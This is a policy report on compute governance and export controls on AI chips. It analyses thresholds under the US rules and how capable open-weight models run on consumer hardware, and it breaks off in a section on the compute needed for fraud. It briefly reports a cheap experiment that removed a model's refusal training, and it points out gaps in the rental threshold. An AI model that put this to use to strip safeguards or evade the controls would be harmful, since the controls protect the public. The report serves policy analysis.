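# Capable AI on unregulated compute, and the use of governable compute for defence

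## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power that developers need to build and run it. "Compute" means both the chips and the calculations they perform. Governments already practise it, through measures ranging from public computing centres for researchers to export controls on advanced chips. Compute governance works best on governable compute, meaning the AI chips in large data centres, which authorities can find, count and withhold. Plenty of other hardware can run AI, and much of it is unregulated compute, which no export or licensing control covers in law or reaches in practice.

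Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) devote most of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to what control over chips could achieve, and end with its limits. They write that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the controls by lowering the cost of any given AI capability. They also advise governments to confine the controls to AI chips. If governments take that advice, many capabilities, including risky ones, will come within reach of what they call "ungovernable" compute. Society will then need to use its more powerful, governable compute to build defences in time, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

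The idea slightly predates the 2024 paper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) modelled how capabilities spread and suggested that the biggest spenders on compute should use their better models to protect everyone else from weaker ones. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote both papers, put the same idea more loosely in a podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper by four of its nineteen authors (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), says that authorship does not mean agreement with every statement. It also notes that several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the subject.

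### Training a model, running it and copying it

The AI models in this report are neural networks. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Training is the computation that sets the weights, adjusting them as it processes enormous amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions.

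A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

Some arithmetic shows the scale. Sastry and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They take Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, to have a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and assume that a training run makes use of 30% of that. A single H100 would then need

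2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,100 years. Twenty thousand of them would finish in 39 days. At the cloud price the authors assume, about $5.60 per chip per hour, the bill comes to roughly $100 million.

Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. The computer passes one question through the finished network without going back over the training data, and it mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. Heim said in 2023 that the chips of the day had 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each and that large models took up half a terabyte to a terabyte, which works out to between seven and 25 chips. That fits the estimate by Sastry and colleagues that one copy of a leading model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips. AI companies use most of their compute for inference (Amazon's cloud division put the share at 90%), but only because they serve so many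 users at once. Someone running a single copy for private use needs far less compute.

Anyone who wants to run a model needs its weights, the file that holds its parameters. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight. Thieves may also obtain weights that a developer meant to keep private. Either way, Sastry and colleagues observe, a person with moderate expertise avoids the whole cost of training. Altering a model can also be cheap. They cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one graphics chip to remove the training that made Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, refuse harmful requests. The altered model complied with the vast majority of them.

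### Why governments can control some chips

Chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of AI compute that make it easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

Large compute clusters are detectable. A cluster that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023 had 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, these draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A load of that size requires permits, a power allocation and a building that satellites can usually detect. However, an owner could put the building underground, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing.

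Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and a cloud company that discovers dangerous use can cut the customer off. Nobody can cut off access to an algorithm in this way. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

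Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how fast they are can calculate the most FLOP it could have performed in a year, and therefore which models it cannot have trained. Nobody can do the same calculation for data. Heim remarked that developers value text from Wikipedia more highly than text from Reddit, but there is no agreed measure of the difference.

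Finally, very few companies control the supply chain for advanced AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, depends on those machines and produces the large majority of the best AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing capacity at over 60%, a wider measure that includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC's position seems little changed, with about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication by Epoch AI's estimate. How long the controls can last depends partly on this concentration. In the interview, Heim said that excludability and quantifiability are fundamental features of hardware, whereas the concentration of the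 industry is a "state of affairs" that could change, though he did not expect it to do so soon.

### Why the authors would leave the rest alone

Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer-scale hardware and chips not meant for AI from controls. They therefore define "ungovernable" compute as compute that governments should mostly leave alone, because controls on it would fail or, even if they worked, would do unwarranted collateral damage.

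They are concerned about damage to privacy, economic growth and the dispersal of power. A rule for all chips would cover phones, laptops and household gadgets, and would let some authority see what people do with them. It would also be harder to enforce, since the supply chain for ordinary chips is far less concentrated. A rule for AI chips would cover far less. The authors estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips manufactured in 2022 (those made with processes labelled 7 nanometres or below, the industry's most advanced) and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

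The 1% figure is probably out of date. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the output of advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1% is a share of chips and the 12% is a share of silicon wafers, and a large AI chip takes up far more of a wafer than a phone chip does. But the same four companies used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, so AI chips remain a distinct product that a regulator can single out.

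An earlier attempt to restrict the use of consumer hardware worked only for a time. During the cryptocurrency boom, Nvidia programmed some of its gaming cards to slow down when they detected the mining of Ethereum, a digital currency. Nvidia then accidentally released software that switched the limit off, and users found ways round it. Heim thought a similar restriction on AI would be even harder, because Ethereum mining leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's memory traffic, and nobody knows what pattern future AI systems will leave.

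Sastry and colleagues accept that their boundary may become less clear. They know of nothing fundamental that stops people from linking many gaming cards together to train a model, with some loss of performance, but in 2024 they judged the most widely scattered version of this infeasible.

### How capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Controls on chips are most effective when a capability requires a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues see all three conditions weakening. Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, each dollar buys more operations, and new methods may let developers split one training run between several smaller data centres.

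Pilz and colleagues give the first two trends a simple form. Write *i* for the money a developer spends on training compute and *p* for the performance of the resulting model. Let *H* convert dollars into operations and *A* convert operations into performance. Then

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time, so each year the same *i* yields a higher *p* (the performance effect) and any fixed *p* takes a smaller *i* (the access effect). The access effect can be large. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

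The access effect lets more people reach a given capability over time, while the performance effect lets the biggest spenders move beyond it. As long as more spending still buys better performance, and everyone has the same algorithms, a company that spends a thousand times as much as its imitators will reach each new level first. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities also to appear first in the models of large investors and spread later.

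The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in open-weight models or on consumer hardware. The preparation window is the part of this lag that defenders can use before others have the same capability without safeguards. A developer who publishes the weights of a leading model can close much of the lag in a day, but the equation leaves this out and includes only falling costs.

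### The argument in numbered steps

Sastry and colleagues never set out their argument formally, but it amounts to five premises and a conclusion, each of which could be wrong for a different reason.

1. Much hardware will stay outside control. This would be false if governments extended licensing to consumer devices and managed to enforce it. It would also be false if people stopped owning fast chips and rented them from a handful of cloud companies, as most AI developers already do.

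2. People can run capable AI systems on that hardware, and will later be able to train them there. The part about running fails if the worrying capabilities exist only in models too large for small machines, or if developers neither publish the weights of such models nor lose them to thieves. The part about training fails if memory or slow connections hold ordinary machines back. Heim noted that the memory on chips has grown much more slowly than their speed.

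3. This happens soon enough to matter. It would not if improvements in algorithms dried up, or if leading companies kept their methods secret and the rest of the world fell decades behind. Heim, extrapolating in 2023, got seven or eight years until a $100,000 budget would train a GPT-4, and then said it would probably take longer.

4. Holders of governable compute get each capability first. They lose this advantage wherever performance has a ceiling, since extra spending then buys almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. They may never have it with specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, about two orders of magnitude less than GPT-4. A modest laboratory could reach a dangerous capability of that kind before any giant did.

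5. They can turn that lead into protection. Whether they can depends on the offence–defence balance: how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even superior models do not help. Protection can also arrive too late. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, made the point about software: an attacker needs one vulnerability, a defender has to close them all, and there may not be enough system operators in the world to install the repairs.

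6. So society should use governable compute for defence. Even if all five premises hold, this does not follow if the same money and effort would prevent more harm through tighter control, or through a decision not to build the capability in the first place. It is also in trouble if work at the frontier shortens the lag it depends on. Heim observed that imitators have an easier time once a stronger model exists for them to learn from.

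Controls on compute have a reduced role in this scheme. In an appendix on open research questions, Sastry and colleagues suggest that governing compute may determine when, to whom and for what purpose a capability becomes available, but not whether it does. If so, a control that delays a capability by two years is only as valuable as what defenders get done in that time. They offer this idea tentatively, asking how far it is correct, and leave open whether the systems that spread will favour offence or defence.

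## Which hardware lies outside the controls

The argument's first premise is that much hardware will stay outside control. Unregulated hardware is still governable if a rule could cover it without an unacceptable burden. Only ungovernable hardware is sure to stay outside control. Governments could choose to regulate the rest, as the United States did for one large category in November 2026.

Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could rent one in Singapore, for example, and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had taken the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).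 Under a new rule that took effect on that date, data centres need a licence to give such customers access to the same chips above a certain volume.

Large, conspicuous clusters can be unregulated too. Export controls don't cover domestic sales, so a company in Texas can buy ten thousand data-centre chips for its own use there without an export licence, even though those chips would be among the easiest to find, count and withhold.

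American rules matter more than anyone else's, since Nvidia is an American company. Hardware can fall outside those rules in five ways:

- It is too slow for the rules to cover, or too slow for a chip not meant for data centres.
- It needs a licence for some destinations and buyers, and this buyer is not one of them.
- It sits in a data centre that rents out less than the volume at which the licence requirement begins.
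- A manufacturer beyond the reach of American law made it.
- Somebody diverted it unlawfully.

### Chips that the rules never covered

BIS sorts chips mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The present form of the test goes back to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The full list entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with this formula:

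TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. TPP is therefore peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times bit length. Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives them the same score for both. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia's H100, at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 990 × 16 = 15,840.

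Any chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under the entry. For chips meant for data centres there is a second test, which begins at 1,600 and uses performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could cut one fast chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sell them together. A data-centre chip comes under control if it has

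- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

Within these bands, BIS treats chips with a performance density of 5.92 or more as strictly as those with a total processing performance above 4,800, and the rest a little less strictly. The November 2026 rule seems to have kept these thresholds. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, lists no change to them.

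Nvidia's V100, the company's best data-centre chip when it came out in 2017, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 125 × 16 = 2,000. That is well under 4,800 but over 1,600, so whether the chip is controlled depends on its density. A chip with this TPP reaches a density of 3.2 only if its silicon measures 625 square millimetres or less. The V100's measures 815, which gives a density of about 2.5, and its TPP is too low for the band that begins at 2,400. It therefore falls outside the entry, partly because its silicon is so large. Embargoes and lists of banned customers still apply to it, as they do to ordinary goods, but exporting it doesn't require an advanced-chip licence. Eight V100s have roughly the same total TPP as one H100.

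The density test does not apply to chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. If their total processing performance is below 4,800, the entry does not cover them, whatever their size. This exempts the chips in phones, laptops and almost all personal computers.

The TPP formula leaves out memory capacity, which matters most for inference, so the test is a better guide to where people can train models than to where they can run them. Apple's Mac Studio of 2025, for example, came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, at least six times as much as a single data-centre chip of 2023. Its graphics processor manages some tens of trillions of operations per second, but would need 300 trillion at 16 bits to reach the threshold.

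It is hard to say how much AI computing power this hardware adds up to. Nearly all chips are outside the controls, but a phone chip does a tiny fraction of the work of an H100, so counting chips greatly overstates the share of computing power outside them.

### Chips controlled for some destinations and buyers

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a higher TPP than the V100. It performs about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,285. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed by assuming that half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. The TPP definition does not allow this.) Its TPP is above 4,800, so the card falls under the entry even though Nvidia did not make it for data centres.

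Shops in Europe sell the RTX 4090 freely even though it is on the control list, because listing a chip only means that an exporter needs a licence for certain destinations. BIS names these destinations by country group. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo. There are more than twenty of them, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that the United States lists over national security and missile technology. Germany is in none of these groups. An exporter sending an RTX 4090 to China needs a licence or has to qualify for an exception that BIS provides for fast chips not meant for data centres.

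For a while the text of the law was much broader. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, required a licence to send chips above the 4,800 line to any country. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally repealed it. In practice, gaming cards never needed a licence for Germany, although the chip entry as it stood in early 2025 suggests that they did.

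The controls depend on the buyer as well as the destination. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the office buying the chips is elsewhere. After companies asked whether this requirement still applied, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

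A gaming PC in Berlin is unregulated if a local student owns it. If the Berlin office of a Shenzhen company orders the same model of graphics card, the seller needs a licence or an exception. This rule is hard to enforce because a shop selling single cards over the counter has little reason to check who owns the companies it sells to.

The student's PC is also among the hardest kinds of hardware to govern. A government could in principle license graphics cards, but it would have to watch what millions of people do at home. Three RTX 4090s have the TPP of one H100, so every million of the cards in private hands would have the combined TPP of about 330,000 H100s. They would be much less useful in practice, because each card has little memory and only household connections would link them.

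### Rented compute below the threshold

The November rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold, in section 744.24 of the export regulations, is an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. Exporters calculate the aggregate by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to the instructions for licence applications, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

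| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | does not count |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 758 |

The control applies only to listed chips and computers that contain them, and the V100 is not listed. A data centre could apparently rent out any number of V100s.

With 757 H100s, a Chinese customer stays just under the line. At 30% of peak speed, the share assumed earlier for GPT-4, the customer gets

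757 × 0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

At that rate, training GPT-4 would take about 2.8 years, too slow to be of much use to a company competing at the frontier. Training AlphaFold 2, the protein model, would take at most five days. The same chips could run perhaps twenty or thirty copies of a leading model from 2023. So the threshold is reasonably well placed to stop a rival from training the largest models on rented chips, but it does little to stop one from training specialised models or running existing ones. TPP also measures speed, and the rule does not limit how long a customer may keep computing.

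BIS anticipated some ways round the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A licence is also necessary if a data centre switches to a prohibited use after the chips arrive. But it is unclear whether sites would count as "linked" if a customer rented 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies. The firm suggests that companies raise how the rule adds sites together in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

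The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of online shops and social media. The exemption depends heavily on operators knowing what their customers are doing, because recommender systems and other AI models can run on the same chips. Data centres that were already supplying significant compute when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so some may still be supplying it without one.

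The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Summaries of the rule list no minimum quantity for this requirement. It does not apply to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports the shipments.

A Malaysian company that installed a cluster of 200 H100s in Malaysia before 19 November can go on renting it to a Chinese customer without a licence, because the cluster's aggregate TPP of about 3.2 million is only about a quarter of the threshold. If the company wants to import 200 more, its supplier needs a licence, whoever the eventual customers are. If the company's parent is Chinese, the supplier needed a licence for the original 200 too.

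The threshold applies only to customers from the D:5 countries and Macau. The control is aimed at rival states, and BIS justifies it on the grounds that advanced models could help military and intelligence work. A criminal group in a friendly country could rent 5,000 H100s without being subject to the control, as long as the cloud company did not notice what the chips were for.

The trade that the rule is meant to stop was large. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says only that the company is suspected of this. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between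 Megaspeed and Nvidia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that would buy 300,000 chips. If they were all H100s, their aggregate TPP would be about 400 times the new threshold. The real number could be quite different, depending on which chips Megaspeed bought and how many Nvidia delivered.

### Chips made beyond the reach of American law

A chip made abroad can still fall under American jurisdiction. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which is how its controls reach TSMC in Taiwan.

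BIS also places the burden of proof on the factories. When a factory wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, BIS presumes that the chip is a data-centre chip above the control line. Without this presumption, a Chinese designer could order AI chips from Taiwan and describe them as something harmless. The factory can rebut the presumption with a data sheet from a chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence.

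A chip that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory makes is much harder for the United States to control. For example, the United States may well claim jurisdiction over a cluster of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in Inner Mongolia if the factory that made them used American equipment. But the chips go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without passing anyone who would ask for an American licence. The United States can still restrict the supplies that go into them. The chip entry covers high-bandwidth memory, for instance, so exporters need a licence to send it to China.

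The cluster is unregulated from Washington's point of view, but Beijing could govern it. It is a large data centre full of AI chips, with a heavy power supply and an owner known to the Chinese government, which could inspect it or shut it down far more easily than it could a thousand gaming PCs. Sastry and colleagues write about what "society" should do with its governable compute. Here only one of the two governments can govern the compute, and whether the cluster is used for anyone's defence depends on relations between them.

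By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google, Amazon and all other designers share the rest, so Chinese-made chips must account for well under 40%. They matter more than that share suggests to a country that can't freely buy the alternatives.

### Chips diverted unlawfully

A diverted chip is one that the law covers but the authorities have lost track of. The usual worry is that a buyer in a third country obtains chips legally and passes them on to China without a licence.

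Nvidia's H200 is hard to classify because some H200s may be in China lawfully. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licensing for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The policy's conditions include a 50% cap on shipments. A Chinese data centre could therefore hold two identical H200s, one licensed and one not, distinguishable only by their sales records.

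Lawful sales also make it less clear how much diversion matters. If Chinese companies can get H200s with a licence, they have less reason to pay smugglers for them. But they still have just as much reason to look for newer chips above the limits, and a customer whom BIS would refuse has no lawful way to buy controlled chips.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled are poor. Johnson writes only that some of the chips in Megaspeed's $12 billion of deals may have gone to China, so that figure is one company's reported purchases, not an estimate of smuggling. Chips that stayed in South-East Asia for Chinese companies to rent are a separate category, because BIS had long held that its rules did not cover such rentals. But Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals of this kind, so the government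 may come to treat some of them as violations.

The official response relies on suppliers and other governments. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. This could work for data-centre chips, which are expensive and mostly ship in large orders, but it would not work for gaming cards.

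The long delay before the measures seems to have been political. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for action for months and that Commerce had blocked it. If McGuire and Bessent are right, large-scale rentals to Chinese companies went unregulated for much of 2026 because officials disagreed about whether to control them, even though they already had the means to do so.

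## Running capable models on unregulated hardware

The argument's second premise is that people can run capable AI systems on hardware outside the controls, and will later be able to train them there. To run a model with public weights, a machine needs enough memory to hold the weights and must read them fast enough to produce answers at a useful speed.

### Memory and speed

The weights of a model take up

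parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

bytes of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB. If its owner rounds each parameter to 4 bits, it takes 16 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from January 2025, has 32 GB of memory and reads it at 1,790 gigabytes per second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. The 4-bit model therefore fills half the card. (It falls under the same export rules as the slower RTX 4090.)

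The model also needs memory for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text. The weights of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from August 2026 with 27 billion parameters, take 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, judges a 24 GB card enough to run it and 32 GB comfortable.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads all the weights and performs two operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

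*pN* ÷ *B* and 2*Nb* ÷ *C*

Here *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *N* the number of parameters, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the number of texts the chip works on at once and *C* the chip's speed in FLOP per second. The first quantity is the time spent reading weights and the second is the time spent calculating. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

For the 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, reading 16 gigabytes of weights at 1,790 gigabytes a second takes about 9 milliseconds, which allows roughly 110 tokens a second. If the card performs 200 trillion operations per second, the calculations for each token of a single text take only 0.3 milliseconds, so most of its arithmetic power goes unused. The TPP score leaves out memory bandwidth as well as memory capacity, so it is also a poor guide to how fast a chip can run a single copy of a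 model.

This problem is worse on ordinary processors. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that a modern desktop or server processor performs about a trillion operations per second and has 50 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Such a processor could generate about three tokens a second with the same model.

These speeds are upper limits. In one test, *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reached about 63% of the limit with a small model on an RTX 3090, an older gaming card. At 63% of its own limit, the RTX 5090 would write about 70 tokens a second, still much faster than anyone reads.

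The largest open-weight models are far too big to fit on one GPU. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, according to its model card. The parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes, not counting working memory.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second, 32-billion-parameter model | Machines needed to hold Kimi K3 |
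|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 210 | 18 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 110 | 44 |
| Mac Studio (2025) | 512 GB | 820 GB/s | 50 | 3 |
| PC without a graphics card | 64 GB | 50 GB/s | 3 | 22 |

Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025, so 44 cards would have cost less than $110,000, plus the cost of the computers to run them. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but a small company or a successful criminal group could. At 575 watts each, the cards would draw about 25 kilowatts, a thousandth of the load of the 20,000-H100 cluster described earlier, and satellites would not detect them. Three Mac Studios would fit on a desk and need no advanced-chip licence.

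K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it would need 47 gaming cards.

### Fitting more ability into the same machine

Quantisation rounds a model's parameters to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves about 75% of the memory, as Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) notes, and the model also runs faster because the chip has less data to read. The model becomes less accurate because rounding slightly changes every parameter. Developers can reduce this loss by training the model with the rounding in place. Kimi's developer describes the savings from doing this at 4 bits as "lossless", though that is its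 own judgement.

Rounding a model's weights more coarsely noticeably reduces its accuracy. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B that rounds each weight to one of three values. Its file was 7.2 GB, about 2 bits per parameter, and it ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. But on one test it got 12 of 47 items right, while the 4-bit version got 19.

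Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. It doesn't increase the memory the small model needs, but somebody has to own or rent the larger model first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its large R1 model into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba's general-purpose model of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier.

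Part of that gain came from a third technique, longer reasoning, because R1's output taught the small model to work through a problem at length before answering. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another model that reasons at length, scored 59% in March 2025. Longer reasoning takes more time and fills up working memory. At 110 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes about three seconds, while one that follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes a minute and a half.

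A mixture-of-experts model has many parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Generating a token therefore requires reading 52 GB instead of 1.4 terabytes. At that rate, 44 gaming cards, each holding some of the layers and working in turn, could generate up to 34 tokens a second.

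With a mixture-of-experts model, the computer reads only some of the weights for each token, but it must store all of them because any expert may be needed for the next token. The owner can keep most of the weights in ordinary memory, which is slower than GPU memory but much cheaper per gigabyte. The company Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on a single RTX 4090 and a large amount of ordinary memory (Local Model Watch, *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行*, 2026).

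A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token is also somewhat less capable than one that uses them all. In April 2025, Alibaba released two reasoning models of nearly the same size. One used all of its 32 billion parameters for each token and scored 67% on GPQA Diamond. The other used about 3 billion of its 30 billion and scored 62%, but its maximum speed was about ten times as high. The gap may be larger in real work. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model that also uses about 3 billion at a time. The model beat Qwen3.8-27B on most published programming benchmarks and wrote about 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s, but in the first independent test of real programming work, it read the code and never edited a file.

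None of these methods improves factual knowledge much. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model can deduce how to solve an equation but has to store the founding year of a student competition. Earlier research that Li cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model could hold at most 8 to 16 GB of facts, and Kimi K3 could hold nearly ninety times as much.

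Li tested this with 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity. If knowledge had been compressing as fast as reasoning ability, the scores of models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number of active parameters.

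So small models should catch up faster in programming or persuasive writing than in fields that depend on obscure facts. But the owner of a small model can partly make up for its missing knowledge by letting it search a collection of documents. Research that Li cites finds that such searches succeed on rare facts that a model can't recall on its own.

### How much compute fraud and disinformation need

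The most direct attempt to connect small models with harm is *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from RAND, an American research institute. Puri measured how fast models are shrinking, then estimated how much compute an attacker would need to run several kinds of fraud and disinformation campaign.

For the first part, Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The leaderboard tests each model on reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions, and Puri averaged six of the scores. Puri then took all the models that had beaten a given average score by a given date and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The year probably ended around May 2025, since most of the paper's web sources date from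 then or earlier.

The best average score on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was a middling result. The measure also depends on what people upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one small model, the typical size falls even though the smallest model able to reach the score has not shrunk.

Separate research finds a similar rate. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures ability per parameter, which doubles about every 3.5 months according to the figure Li quotes, or grows nearly elevenfold in a year. However, both estimates rest on benchmarks, and developers can tune small models to do well on those. Puri acknowledges this problem, as does Epoch AI in a caveat to its finding that in August 2025 one RTX 5090 could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier.

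For the campaigns, Puri took the scale from real cases:

- a fraud by email against a company with about 1,000 employees, which lost more than $46 million in 2015
- a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum
- DeepNude, a program that makes fake nude images, at a volume of about 100,000 images
- telephone fraud with cloned voices, where the software has to reply within a second or two

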